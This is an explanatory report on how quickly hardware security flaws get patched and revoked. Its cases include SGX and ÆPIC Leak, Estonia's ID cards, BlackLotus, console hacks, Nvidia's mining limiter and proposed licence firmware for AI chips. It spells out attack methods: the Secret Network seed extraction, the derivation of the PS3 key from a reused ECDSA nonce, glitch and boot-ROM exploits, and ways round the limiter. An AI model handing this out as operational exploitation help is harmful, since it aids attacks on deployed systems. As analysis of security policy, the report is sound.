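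The change has taken longer than planned. The Android Open Source Project's *Remote Key Provisioning* dates the feature to Android 12, and Bires expected it to become mandatory with Android 13. According to Android Developers, it was still optional under Android 15, and only phones that launch with Android 16 must use it exclusively.

In February 2026 Google also began moving remotely provisioned phones to a new *root certificate*, which verifiers use to check all the certificates below it. The switch took full effect on 10 April, according to Bayton, a website about managing Android devices. Verifiers that hadn't added the new certificate began to reject most modern Android devices, even though nothing was wrong with them.

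Older phones with factory-installed keys can't replace them, so they stay on the old root. As long as a verifier accepts these phones, a thief can pose as one of them using a factory key whose theft hasn't been discovered.

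## How quickly real fleets have been patched

Most owners of computers, phones and identity cards may delay or forget security updates, but they don't object to them and gain nothing from keeping a flaw. Their patching rates therefore give a rough upper limit on what renewal can achieve, since owners who oppose an update are unlikely to install it faster.

How quickly a fleet is patched depends on which delay is measured. Manufacturers may release a fix quickly, but owners may take months to install it, or verifiers may take months to start rejecting machines without it.

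### How long board makers take

The largest count covers Intel's SGX. Because SGX assumes that the operating system may be hostile, Intel relies on BIOS updates to deliver microcode fixes. *SoK* collected every BIOS update it could find from six computer and board makers: ASRock, Dell, Gigabyte, HP, Lenovo and MSI. The release notes were too inconsistent to show what each update fixed, so *SoK* searched the files themselves for microcode. It identified about 173,000 microcode updates. About 5,300 of these were the first fix for one of six known SGX vulnerabilities on a particular product.

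The median company had a median delay of 52 days between public disclosure and the release of a fix. HP was fastest at 25 days and Lenovo slowest at 125. Some products had the fix before disclosure, while others waited many months. Intel caused part of the delay for one of the six flaws by publishing a fix three months after acknowledging the problem.

The researchers also measured how long new microcode took to reach other products after it first appeared in a BIOS update, and they included microcode that fixed no security flaw.

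| What the researchers measured | Median | Fastest company | Slowest company |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGX fixes, from public disclosure | 52 days | 25 (HP) | 125 (Lenovo) |
| All Intel microcode, from its first appearance in a BIOS | 61 days | 37 (HP and MSI) | 329 (Lenovo) |
| All AMD microcode, from its first appearance in a BIOS | 98 days | just over 70 (MSI) | 1,043 (Lenovo) |

The researchers suspect their method exaggerates Lenovo's AMD figure, and they couldn't explain why AMD's microcode spreads more slowly than Intel's. Security fixes spread faster than routine microcode updates, but both are slow compared with ordinary software. *SoK* cites a study in which 78.8 percent of software vulnerabilities had a fix by the day of disclosure.

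Even 52 days is optimistic. It leaves out products that never got a fix, because companies sometimes delete old updates and the researchers couldn't tell whether a fix had been deleted or had never existed. It also covers only the time until an update was available to download. The researchers couldn't see which BIOS version people's machines were running, but they suspected that many owners never update, since installing a BIOS is usually a manual job and can damage the board if it goes wrong.

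One proposal in *SoK* is for Intel to deliver SGX fixes through its Management Engine, a separate controller built into its platforms, so that fixes would not have to wait for board makers to release a new BIOS. *SoK* leaves the practical difficulties to future work.

More recently, *Aftershock* (2026) traced fixes for flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of Android, into the firmware of Google's Pixel phones. The median time from the original Linux patch to a Pixel release was 181 days. Most of that time passed after the fix had reached Android's common kernel, which Google maintains, so a company that controls both the operating system and the phone can still be slow. Nine combinations of flaw and phone model still had no fix after a median wait of at least 154 days.

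The 181 days for phones and the 52 for SGX are not directly comparable, because the phone count starts at the Linux patch and the SGX count at public disclosure. But *Aftershock* found that disclosure usually followed the patch by only a few weeks. Linux patches are also public, so attackers can study a fix from the day it appears. Comparable figures for data-centre GPU firmware are hard to find, which makes it harder to predict how fast a fleet of AI chips could recover.

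### When unpatched processors stayed trusted

Unpatched SGX machines lose their trusted status only at the end of TCB recovery. In 2022 this step came months after the attack was public.

The flaw, known as ÆPIC Leak or xAPIC, was in how some Intel processors handled reads from their interrupt controller. A misaligned read returned leftover data from an internal buffer, which could include an enclave's contents and keys. Most of the dates come from *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, the *SoK* researchers' website at SGX.Fail.

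| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 December 2021 | The discoverers report the flaw privately to Intel |
| 9 August 2022 | The flaw becomes public |
| 1 October 2022 | The *SoK* researchers confirm that it breaks the Secret Network, a blockchain built on SGX |
| 4 October 2022 | The Secret Network stops admitting new machines |
| 2 November 2022 | It readmits processor types without the flaw |
| 29 November 2022 | Date of Intel's TCB recovery for the first group of platforms |
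| January 2023 | Planned recovery for some popular servers and desktops |
| 7 March 2023 | Intel's original deadline for the recovery |

Intel had eight months' warning before disclosure and then planned to let unpatched machines keep their trusted status for up to seven more months. It brought the date forward after the *SoK* researchers reported their findings, but unpatched machines still kept that status for 112 days after disclosure, even though the attack code was public.

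Fixes take a median of 52 days to become available, so some grace period is hard to avoid. But two months after disclosure, Intel's attestation service still rated affected machines TRUSTED, its best rating, which should mean that they have fixes for all known flaws. A cautious customer who insisted on that rating would have accepted these machines.

### How the Secret Network lost its master key

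Most blockchains are public, so anyone can read every transaction. The Secret Network encrypts transactions and processes them inside SGX enclaves on its members' machines. Each enclave must read the data, so they all held the same 32-byte secret, the *consensus seed*, from which the network derived its decryption keys. The seed had not changed since the network began. In October 2022 the network's currency had a total market value of about $150 million.

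Members who wanted to propose new blocks needed a deposit of about $35,000, but a machine that didn't propose blocks could join just by passing attestation. The developers allowed this so that services such as transaction search sites could query the encrypted data. The network's documentation said that members needed server hardware, and the published attack covered only other types of processor, so people in the network thought they were safe. The researchers noticed that one line of Intel server chips, Rocket Lake, was recent enough to be vulnerable, and they bought a server that used it.

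Their attack had four steps:

1. They registered the server in the normal way. An existing member's enclave checked its attestation and encrypted the seed for the new enclave, which stored it on disk in a file sealed with a key from the processor.
2. They made the enclave open the file and interrupted it just after it had expanded the sealing key into a series of *round keys*, the working keys that AES encryption uses.
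3. ÆPIC Leak exposed only parts of the round keys. Each one follows from the one before by a known rule, so the researchers could calculate the missing bytes and work back to the sealing key.
4. They decrypted the file and read the seed.

With the seed, they could have reconstructed every user's private balances and payments since the network began. They decrypted only their own transactions and published a signed message proving they had held the key. The attack did not let them steal money, because the network's record of who owns what doesn't depend on SGX.

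Once the developers knew, they quickly revoked their own access keys for Intel's attestation service, which stopped any new machine from joining. In November they removed vulnerable machines and deleted the secrets stored on them. They didn't have to wait for Intel's recovery, because each attestation report contained a group number that identifies the processor type and microcode version. Intel doesn't publish what the numbers mean, but it helped the developers identify the groups affected by ÆPIC Leak. A verifier can therefore act before the manufacturer does if attestations contain enough detail and somebody is willing to interpret that detail.

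None of this could restore the secrecy of old transactions, which are stored in encrypted form on a public blockchain where anyone can copy them. An attacker who joined the network during the 56 days between disclosure and the freeze could keep the sealed file and decrypt it years later on a machine that never installed the patch. A new seed protects only later transactions, and in 2022 the network had no working way to change the seed.

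Whether anyone else took the seed is disputed. Secret Network (2022) reported that only about 20 vulnerable machines had joined since the flaw became public, including the researchers' own, and that it had matched nearly all the others to known members. It was confident that no data had leaked. SGX.Fail replied that the register can't settle the question. If a vulnerable machine had passed attestation before the freeze, a member could have used an ordinary machine to prepare a copy of the seed for it without leaving an entry on the blockchain. The network called this possible in theory but implausible, and it may well be right that nobody did this, but the records it examined could not have shown it.

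Secret Network was better prepared for the memory-bus attacks of autumn 2025. It says it released an upgrade before the researchers published. The upgrade stopped new machines from joining, limited membership to a list of trusted operators and changed the seed. The network relied on these measures because no patch was expected, and it gave up open membership at least temporarily.

### PowerDVD and the verifier's dilemma

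After a break, a verifier has to decide how soon to reject unpatched machines. Rejecting them at once turns away customers whose computer maker hasn't released a fix yet, but waiting lets anyone with an unpatched machine use the published attack to steal the verifier's secrets. *SoK* calls this the developer's dilemma, though *verifier's dilemma* describes it better, since whoever checks the attestations makes the choice.

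CyberLink's PowerDVD was the only program licensed to play ultra-high-definition Blu-ray discs on a PC. It kept the disc keys inside an SGX enclave. CyberLink's server requested an attestation before sending the keys to a computer, but it also accepted computers that Intel's service had marked as out of date.

The researchers used Foreshadow, an attack published in 2018, to extract the attestation key from an unpatched laptop processor. They wrote a short program that signed false attestations with this key, and ran CyberLink's key-download code outside SGX. The server accepted the attestations and sent the disc keys. The researchers loaded the keys into a modified version of VLC, a free video player, and played a disc on a Linux machine with no SGX support.

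Intel's recovery from Foreshadow had worked to the extent that its service correctly reported the laptop as out of date. CyberLink chose to ignore the warning, understandably, since its customers were ordinary film viewers who could hardly be expected to install a new BIOS every few months to watch a disc they had bought. Intel had also dropped SGX from its newer consumer processors, so CyberLink's customers had to use older hardware, some of which could no longer reach trusted status.

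Rejecting only some vulnerable machines doesn't help much either. Suppose 50,000 of CyberLink's million customers have vulnerable machines. If CyberLink rejected half of those machines, it would lose 25,000 customers and gain almost nothing, because an attacker needs only one machine that the server still accepts. It would lose customers at every step but get most of the benefit only when it rejected the last vulnerable machine. Film studios presumably suffer more than CyberLink does from leaked disc keys, which gives CyberLink even more reason to be lenient.

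*SoK* recommended that CyberLink divide its customers into small groups with different disc keys, so that it could trace a pirated film to one group and revoke that group's key. This would reduce the damage from accepting outdated machines, which the researchers expected CyberLink to keep doing.

A regulator that checks AI chips by attestation would face a similar choice if rejecting unpatched chips meant shutting down a hospital's or a bank's computing service. The regulator could more easily be strict if it had set the patching deadline before anyone found a flaw.

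### Estonia's identity cards in 2017

Estonia faced the same choice for more than half its population, and chose to be strict. Its identity cards contain a chip with private keys, which people use to log in to services and sign documents. In 2017 researchers found a flaw in Infineon chips that would eventually have let an attacker calculate a card's private key from its public key, without having the card. The flaw affected at least a billion chips worldwide, including those in about 800,000 Estonian cards.

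The Estonian authorities learned of the problem from the researchers in late August. The Estonian Information System Authority complained in *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) that the usual sources, including notification by vendors, had failed. On 2 November the government decided to block the affected certificates, which services use to identify a key's owner. According to ID.ee (2017), the government knew of no identity theft at the time, but it argued that a digital state depends on trust. The police suspended 760,000 certificates at midnight on 3 November.

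Owners could then renew their certificates at a police service point, or at home with a card reader and an internet connection. ERR News' *Ratas* reported that about 180,000 people had done so by the following Thursday, 144,500 of them remotely. The total reached 352,000 by 22 December, about three-quarters of them remote renewals, according to the Estonian Information System Authority's *Half of the suspended ID-cards have been renewed* (2017).

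By the end of March 2018, holders had renewed 494,000 of the affected Estonian ID cards. The Estonian Information System Authority's *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* (2018) puts this at 95 percent of the cards that people used electronically, but it was only a little over 60 percent of all the affected cards. Most of the rest had not been used electronically for a year. On 1 April the authorities revoked the certificates of almost 300,000 unrenewed cards. About 30,000 of the people who had not renewed had used their card electronically at least once.

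Several things made this possible:

- Estonia had built remote updating into the system before it needed it. It still could not reach every card. ERR News' *18,000 people unable to update their ID cards remotely* explains that the oldest affected cards dated from before the feature existed, so their owners had to visit a service point.
- The cards already contained several cryptographic libraries, which gave the developers an alternative to the flawed one. The Authority thought that Estonia would have suffered much more without them.
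- The authorities suspended the certificates first and revoked them only five months later. Other countries revoked theirs immediately. Under a suspension, a stolen key stopped working at once, but the owner could still get the card working again from home.
- Doing nothing was inconvenient. The card gave access to nearly 5,000 public and private services, and most of them no longer offered a satisfactory paper alternative. It remained valid as an identity and travel document, however, so nobody lost the ability to prove who they were in person.

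The unrenewed cards did little harm because services that checked the certificates would reject their signatures, whoever made them. The owners also had good reason to cooperate, since a thief would have impersonated them. Checks by others would still help with a governed AI chip, but its owner might prefer the old firmware.

Renewal did nothing for encrypted documents that an attacker had already copied, which the old private key would still open.

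### Microsoft and BlackLotus

Microsoft has moved much more slowly on a similar problem with Windows PCs. BlackLotus is a *bootkit*, malware that loads before the operating system and can then control it. It gets past secure boot by exploiting a flaw in old versions of the Windows boot manager, the program that starts Windows. These versions still have valid signatures, so Microsoft has to make PCs reject them.

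Microsoft's *How to manage the Windows Boot Manager revocations for Secure Boot changes* (2023) describes a rollout in phases. The first fixes came out on 9 May 2023, but an administrator had to turn on the protection by hand. A simpler procedure followed in July. At first, Microsoft tried to list the vulnerable boot managers individually. In April 2024 it switched to blocking the 2011 certificate behind the signatures of all its earlier boot managers, which it considered more reliable. Since July 2024 the full procedure has had four steps:

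1. Add a new certificate, issued in 2023, to the list of trusted signers in the PC's firmware.
2. Install a boot manager signed under the new certificate.
3. Add the 2011 certificate to the firmware's list of forbidden signers. The PC then rejects every older Windows boot manager.
4. Store a minimum version number in the firmware, as an anti-rollback counter that the boot manager itself checks.

Step 4 works only for boot managers that contain this check, so Microsoft needs step 3 to block the earlier ones. Windows enforces the order of the steps because a PC that blocked the old certificate before it had a new boot manager couldn't start.

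The protection is still off by default because it can disable machines that nobody has attacked. Existing recovery discs and USB drives stop working, so someone whose PC fails to start may have no way to repair it. Reformatting the disk doesn't undo the change. Microsoft also found firmware that couldn't store the new lists correctly. Microsoft blocked the procedure on Arm-based PCs with faulty Qualcomm firmware, and on some HP models until their owners updated the firmware. Some VMware virtual machines would not start after the change. Microsoft advises organisations to test one device of each type before updating the rest.

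Caution was reasonable in 2023, when a rushed revocation might have done more damage than BlackLotus. The case for keeping the protection optional is less clear three years later. Microsoft said it would not make the revocation compulsory before January 2026 and would give at least six months' notice. By late August 2026 it had not announced a date, so if it gives the promised notice, compulsory revocation can't begin before late February 2027, nearly four years after the first fix.

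Meanwhile, Microsoft had to complete the first half of the procedure anyway, because its 2011 certificates were due to expire between June and October 2026. Help Net Security's *Microsoft begins Secure Boot certificate update for Windows devices* (2026) quotes a Microsoft director who called replacing them one of the largest coordinated security maintenance efforts in the Windows ecosystem. Some machines needed a firmware update from their manufacturer before they could accept the new certificates. After about two years of cautious rollout, the June 2026 update extended the replacement to most consumer PCs, according to Windows Latest's *Microsoft released the Windows 11 Secure Boot update for all PCs* (2026).

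Maldonado (2026), in *Los certificados Secure Boot de Windows caducan y la seguridad se resiente*, reports that all four of the old certificates had expired by late October. Expiry does not revoke a certificate, so a PC that missed the new ones still starts normally with its old boot manager. Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* explains that such a PC can no longer receive boot manager fixes or new revocation lists. Microsoft therefore can no longer use its normal channel to update the PCs that are furthest behind.

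Owners could also bypass compulsory revocation. If a PC fails to start after the change, Microsoft instructs the user to turn off secure boot and, where the firmware allows it, reset the lists to their factory settings. Anyone with access to the firmware menu can take the same steps to run an old boot manager again.

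## When the owner wants the device to stay broken

Games console owners often object to security fixes, whereas someone who turns off secure boot to rescue a PC has no objection to Microsoft's fix. A flaw may let console owners run home-made programs, back up saved games or play games they haven't paid for, and the next update may take that away. Cryptocurrency miners had an even stronger motive to object when Nvidia restricted its graphics cards in 2021, because the restriction cost them money every day.

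A manufacturer can't make these owners install an update, but it can fix the hardware it hasn't sold yet and withhold something that owners of older devices still want.

### The Nintendo Switch

Nintendo lets the Switch run only software it has approved. Its firmware updates burn fuses in the console's processor, Nvidia's Tegra X1, to stop owners from going back to flawed versions. JonLuca's *How the Nintendo Switch prevents downgrades by irreparably blowing its own fuses* explains that the bootloader, an early part of the start-up software, checks these fuses. If more are burned than there should be for the installed firmware, the console won't start. JonLuca finds the method worrisome because it permanently changes the customer's device.

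In April 2018 Kate Temkin of the hacking group ReSwitched published Fusée Gelée, an attack on the Tegra X1's boot ROM, which has a recovery mode that accepts commands over USB. NIST's *CVE-2018-6242* describes the flaw as a buffer overflow, meaning the code writes more data than fits in the space set aside for it. According to Cyber Defense Magazine, a specially made USB request puts the attacker's data on the stack, where the processor keeps track of what to run next. The attacker then controls the small processor that manages start-up and can load any code onto the main ones. HotHardware's *Nintendo Switch With BootROM Patch Hits Retail* reports that this happens before the chip locks away its secrets, so the attacker can also read keys from the fuses.

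The fuse counter did not stop the attacker, because the bootloader counts the fuses and the attacker takes control before the bootloader runs. The attacker's own loader can skip the check and can also start newer firmware without burning more fuses.

Nvidia's notice, which Threatpost quotes, stressed that nobody could use the flaw remotely, but that did nothing to stop console owners.

Temkin explained that the boot ROM can take small patches, but only in the factory. Corrected consoles reached the shops within months. TechRadar's *Nintendo Switch hardware patch reportedly found in brand new units* says that the correction used "iPatches", pieces of code stored in the processor's fuses. It put the number of older consoles at nearly 20 million and suggested that those with version 5 of the firmware were safe. The claim about version 5 seems to be wrong. The hackers' guide that JonLuca quotes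 says that consoles made before the middle of 2018 are vulnerable on any firmware unless the owner sends them in for repair, which fits a flaw in code that runs before the firmware.

Nintendo sold more than 150 million Switches, and about 13 percent of them are vulnerable units. The factory correction kept that share low because the flaw became public only a year after the console went on sale. Hackers later produced add-on chips that break the corrected consoles by disturbing the supply voltage, but somebody has to solder one into each console, whereas breaking an older Switch takes only a cable and something to short two contacts.

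Cisco used the same Nvidia processor in some of its products and closed the hole with an update. Cisco (2018) says that the update permanently disables recovery mode, even if the customer later goes back to older software. The flawed routine is still in the chip, but nobody can reach it. So a boot ROM flaw can sometimes be closed after sale if the chip has a permanent switch that blocks access to it. HotHardware reports that Nintendo and Nvidia couldn't fix the Switch with an update. Cisco's customers had good reason to install its fix, but a similar one for the Switch would have missed the owners who mattered most, because those who wanted to keep the flaw would have stayed on the old firmware.

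### The Xbox 360

Microsoft was already burning fuses to prevent downgrades on the Xbox 360 in 2007. Two firmware versions had a flaw in the hypervisor, the program that supervises all other software on the console, and owners could use the flaw to run their own code. Microsoft fixed it, and the fuses were meant to keep updated consoles from going back to either version.

Some owners responded by removing a small resistor from the main board. The resistor carried the voltage that the processor needed to burn fuses, so without it the count could no longer rise. Owners had to do this before installing the update, and it took a few minutes with a soldering iron.

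In August 2011 a hacker called GliGli published the *reset glitch hack*, which made the fuse count largely irrelevant. The method slows the processor and sends a pulse to its reset line while the boot software is comparing the hash of its next stage with a stored value. The pulse is too short to restart the processor, but it can make the comparison succeed when the values differ. The console then runs a modified boot stage, which can ignore the fuses. About one attempt in four succeeded, so a small circuit board inside the console kept trying until one did.

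Microsoft couldn't end the attack with an update, because the weakness was in how the processor reacted to the pulse. It changed the boot software, which stopped the original method on some models until hackers adapted it. New hardware was more effective, and the last version of the main board, from 2014, resisted the attack. For the tens of millions of consoles already sold, the only remaining protection was that someone had to fit a circuit board to each one.

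### The PlayStation 3

The PlayStation 3's security failed when hackers calculated, rather than stole, the keys that Sony used to sign its software. They derived the keys from signatures that Sony had published.

Sony used ECDSA, a common signature scheme in which the signer must choose a new secret number k for every signature. A signature consists of two numbers. The first, r, depends only on k. The second is

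s = (H(m) + r × d) / k,

where H(m) is the hash of the file, d is the private key, and the arithmetic is modulo a large prime number. An outsider knows s, r and H(m), but one equation isn't enough to find both k and d. Sony, however, used the same k each time. Two files m₁ and m₂ signed with the same key then have the same r, and subtracting one equation from the other removes d:

k = (H(m₁) − H(m₂)) / (s₁ − s₂).

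The first equation then gives the private key:

d = (s₁ × k − H(m₁)) / r.

A group called fail0verflow presented this at a hacker conference in Berlin in December 2010. A few days later George Hotz, already known for unlocking the iPhone, published a key for one of the console's first boot stages. Sony sued him and they settled a few months later, but by then the key was public.

Sony couldn't replace the compromised boot stage on consoles it had sold, so those consoles went on accepting signatures made with the leaked key. In March 2011 it released firmware that started the console without depending on that stage, much as AMD later worked around its faulty microcode check. Owners who wanted to keep running unsigned programs had to stay on version 3.55 or earlier.

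The repair lasted until October 2012, when keys for an even earlier part of the start-up process leaked. Hackers could then decrypt Sony's new firmware and make modified versions. Consoles that shipped with version 3.55 or earlier stayed permanently vulnerable. Even after an update, someone with the right equipment could write the old firmware back to the console's memory chips. Sony gave later models different boot code, which rejected software signed with the old keys.

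### New games and online play

Between March 2011 and October 2012, PlayStation 3 owners had to choose between old and current firmware. Old firmware let them run their own programs and pirated copies of older games, but Sony required current firmware for online play, and most new games needed it too. Owners who wanted the latest releases therefore had a good reason to give up the break, without Sony having to inspect anybody's console. The pressure to update grew with each new game.

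Withholding new games from owners who refuse updates works only if the update closes the break. On an older Switch, it doesn't. JonLuca explains that when Nintendo releases an update, hackers usually have to adjust their *custom firmware*, a modified version of the console's system software. The owner can then install the new firmware and play the new games while keeping the break. The same was true of an Xbox 360 with a glitch board. A flaw in the boot ROM or the circuit takes away most of the manufacturer's power to withhold new games, since the owner no longer has to refuse updates.

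Online play is harder to regain because it depends on the manufacturer's servers. Engadget noted in *Hackers find an 'unpatchable' way to breach the Nintendo Switch* (2018) that Nintendo might be able to detect hacked consoles and lock them out. TechRadar later reported that Nintendo was banning consoles caught online with pirated games. But the threat of a ban deters an owner only until the ban is imposed, because afterwards there is no online access left to lose. An owner who plays alone may not mind a ban, and one who does can buy a second console.

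Reliable figures for how much piracy these measures prevented are hard to find. The nearly 20 million older Switches are an upper limit on how many consoles were open to the cheap version of the attack, but many of their owners will never have heard of it, and others may have used it only for home-made software. Engadget pointed out that access to the system doesn't automatically mean that games can be copied. The PlayStation 3 gives somewhat better evidence, since for nineteen months refusing the update had real consequences and hackers had no general way around them. How many owners installed it for that reason is still a guess.

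Nintendo can tolerate a few hundred thousand hacked consoles, but a rule about AI chips might have to be effective against the few owners most willing to put up with inconvenience.

### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia's mining limiter is the closest precedent for a restricted AI chip. It restricted what kind of computation a chip could do at full speed, and it targeted people who bought chips in bulk and ran them for profit.

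In early 2021, people could earn money by using graphics cards to do calculations for the cryptocurrency Ethereum. These miners bought so many cards that gamers struggled to find any. Nvidia responded by limiting Ethereum mining on its new GeForce RTX 3060, as Wuebbling (2021) announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*. The card's driver (the software through which a computer controls it) would look for specific features of Ethereum's mining algorithm and cut the *hash rate*, the speed of mining, by about half. Miners could instead buy a new line of cards, CMP, which had no display outputs and so were useless to gamers.

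Ethereum mining was comparatively easy to recognise because it consists almost entirely of reading memory at random addresses. Nvidia was also confident that owners couldn't remove the mining limit. It said a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's BIOS prevented this, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'*.

The limit made mining less attractive but not unprofitable. In *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, Smith (2021) put the profit from an unrestricted card at about $5 a day. At that rate, a miner would recover the list price of $329, which few buyers could get, in about 66 days. If profit fell in line with the hash rate, half speed would extend this to about 132 days. A miner who expected the boom to last longer than that would still buy.

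#### The driver that nobody could recall

The RTX 3060 went on sale on 25 February 2021. By the middle of March, Nvidia had itself removed the card's mining limit by releasing driver 470.05 to developers and members of Microsoft's Windows test programme. Two German websites found that cards using the driver could mine at full speed. Nvidia confirmed that the driver contained code meant for internal development and withdrew it.

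By then it was too late, because the cards checked that a driver carried Nvidia's signature, and this one did. The driver had no expiry date, so it would keep working indefinitely, and enough people had downloaded it that copies would always be available. A revocation list would have reached the cards only through an update, which miners had no reason to install because, as one reader commented under Smith's article, they don't need the latest features.

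The mistake didn't fully unlock every card. The driver was for Windows, while large mining operations mostly used Linux. Some of Nvidia's other checks also still worked, including whether a card had a monitor attached and how wide its connection to the main board was. Miners often run many cards with no monitor over narrow connections, so a small miner with one card in an ordinary PC could pass these checks more easily than a large operation could.

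#### The hardware response

Nvidia then changed the cards it had yet to ship. Smith (2021) reported in *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle* that RTX 3060 cards shipping from the middle of May would need driver 466.27 or newer. Nvidia develops several series of drivers in parallel, which is why 466.27 had a lower number than the faulty 470.05 even though it was newer. A card that only compared the two numbers would have accepted the faulty driver, so Nvidia must have distinguished old drivers from new ones some other way.

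Nvidia didn't explain how the change worked. Smith guessed that the company had burned a fuse or two in the new chips so that they would reject the older BIOS. The newer BIOS would then reject older drivers, and the newer driver would enforce the limit. He compared this to the security of games consoles, which Nvidia had experience with from the Switch.

According to *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080* (Smith, 2021), newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards also had the limiter and required a minimum driver version from late May. Nvidia had been selling these models without a limit since the autumn of 2020, so it labelled the new ones "Lite Hash Rate", or LHR. It exempted the RTX 3090 because that card's high price made it less popular with miners.

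Wuebbling said in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that the reduced rate didn't apply to cards already sold. But the restriction spread quickly through new supply. Limited cards made up over 80 percent of that quarter's GeForce shipments from the same generation of chips, according to the earnings call transcribed in Statementdog's *輝達 (NVDA) 2022 Q2 法說會逐字稿*.

#### The bypass

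The new cards closed off the old driver, so miners worked on the limiter itself.

| Date | What happened | Ethereum mining speed on limited cards |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | The RTX 3060 goes on sale | About 50% |
| March 2021 | Nvidia releases driver 470.05 | Up to 100% on the RTX 3060 |
| May 2021 | New cards reject the old driver | About 50% |
| August 2021 | The mining program NBMiner partly bypasses the limiter | Up to 70% |
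| May 2022 | The mining company NiceHash announces a full bypass | 100% on most models |
| Soon afterwards | NiceHash partly bypasses the newest version of the limiter | 90% on the two remaining models |
| October 2022 | Nvidia removes the limiter | 100% |

PC Gamer's *Nvidia's mining limiter hacked* reported that NBMiner worked with the latest drivers on both Windows and Linux. Its users didn't have to change the firmware, forge a signature or return to an old version, so the fuses and the minimum driver version didn't stop it. In October 2021 another program, T-Rex, got around the limit by mining two currencies at once, according to ForkLog's *Nvidia rules out full unlock of LHR GPUs for Ethereum mining* (2021). Both results suggest that miners were bypassing the part of the driver that recognised Ethereum, without breaking the signature checks.

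In December 2021 Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that a complete unlock would not be possible. The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022) reported that NiceHash announced a complete unlock five months later. TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* reports that a Polish website verified the claim. NiceHash didn't reveal its method. Mann, in *Miners rejoice, gamers despair as NiceHash announces 100% LHR unlock*, presumed that NiceHash wanted to make a fix harder. But Nvidia could have studied the program the way attackers study patches.

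Two newer models, the RTX 3050 and the 12-gigabyte RTX 3080, had a revised limiter that the first full bypass didn't cover. Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* reported that NiceHash soon recovered most of their speed as well. That bypass needed a recent Nvidia driver, so Nvidia could have responded with a fix in a later driver, but the fix would have reached only miners who chose to install it. The bypass was a free download that worked on every card a miner had, so it cost almost nothing per device.

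Ethereum ended mining on 15 September 2022, and Nvidia dropped the limiter from its drivers about a month later. PC Gamer tested an RTX 3080 Ti on a similar currency for *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* and found that the new driver raised its hash rate from 75 million to over 103 million calculations per second.

#### Did the limiter do its job?

The limit kept the May 2021 cards at about half speed for roughly three months and at about 70 percent for most of the following nine. At 70 percent, the $329 card in the earlier calculation would pay for itself in 94 days, compared with 66 for an unrestricted one. The extra 28 days are a nuisance but would hardly deter a miner while mining is profitable. After the full bypass, miners had a little over four months at full speed before Ethereum mining ended.

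The limiter's effect on sales is unclear. In PC Gamer's *Miners say Nvidia's cryptocurrency limiter hasn't deterred them from buying GPUs*, miners called the limiter pointless, though they had an interest in saying so. Kress expected large miners to turn to the CMP cards, but ForkLog reports that CMP sales fell from $266 million to $105 million between the second and third quarters of 2021. Government bans on mining and Ethereum's planned change may explain part of the fall. Nvidia admitted it didn't know what share of its gaming cards went to miners, so it couldn't measure whether the limiter was working.

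Nvidia also had little to withhold from miners. A console maker controls access to new games and servers, but a miner who has bought a graphics card needs nothing more from its manufacturer. New drivers make games run faster, which a miner doesn't care about, and the Ethereum network paid for calculations regardless of how the card produced them.

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* argues that its licensing firmware for AI chips would probably be simpler to build than the mining limiter, because it wouldn't have to tell one kind of work from another. Miners seem to have beaten the limiter at that step. A rule that permitted only some AI work would again require the firmware to tell workloads apart, and there is no reason to expect AI training to be as easy to recognise as Ethereum mining was.

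### What each manufacturer could withhold

| Device | What an owner who refused could lose | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Xbox 360 | Online play, and new games that needed newer firmware | The glitch attack let owners run new firmware and keep the break. Microsoft could still ban their consoles from its online service. |
| PlayStation 3 | Online play and most new games | Refusal had a real price for about nineteen months, until further keys leaked. |
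| Nintendo Switch made before mid-2018 | Online play; new games only until hackers adapted their firmware | Nintendo banned consoles caught with pirated games, but the boot ROM stayed open. |
| First RTX 3060 cards | Driver improvements for games | Owners could keep using the faulty driver to mine. |
| Graphics cards with the limiter of May 2021 | Driver improvements for games | Miners recovered part of the speed in three months and, on most models, all of it within a year. |

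## Expiring licences and other ways to make an owner update

An anti-rollback counter stops an owner from going back to old firmware, but it doesn't make the owner install new firmware. It also lets an owner update to a flawed version. Suppose version 4 has a serious flaw, version 5 fixes it, and a chip is still on version 3. The chip's counter stands at 3, so even years later the owner can install version 4 and exploit the flaw. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* warns that a single flawed release could remain exploitable indefinitely on chips last updated before it came out.

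A commenter in the online discussion *Some hard problems with anti tampering and their relevance for GPU off-switches* asked why an owner shouldn't run GPUs in an underground bunker, "using the old most broken firmware". The reply was that whoever authorises the GPUs to run would refuse until the owner had updated the firmware and sent proof. A chip with an expiring licence needs a new one from a regulator every few days or weeks, unlike the graphics cards that cryptocurrency miners bought from Nvidia.

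### A licence measured in clock cycles

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* calls its design *offline licensing*. A regulator issues small signed files, each of which lets one chip run for a set number of clock cycles, the ticks of the processor's internal clock. The file contains the chip's device ID, a licence number and the allowance. After secure boot, the chip does the following:

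1. It looks in its memory for a licence it hasn't used.
2. It checks the signature against the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware.
3. It checks that the device ID is its own and that the licence number is higher than any it has used before.
4. It permanently records the licence number and adds the allowance to a meter.
5. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence. If there is none, it reports an error and refuses to compute.

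The device ID prevents an owner from using one licence on thousands of chips, and the rising number prevents reuse on the same chip. The design counts clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and the total closely follows running time. Many chips also have several clocks, which the firmware could compare to detect tampering.

The example licence in the proposal allows 10¹⁵ cycles. If the chip runs at 1.7 GHz, an assumed but realistic speed, the licence lasts

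10¹⁵ / (1.7 × 10⁹) ≈ 588,000 seconds, or about 6.8 days.

Step 4 needs memory that the owner can't restore to an earlier state. The proposal suggests using spare fuses, and its guess is that a chip might have tens or hundreds of them. If each licence burns one fuse, the number of fuses limits how short a licence can be.

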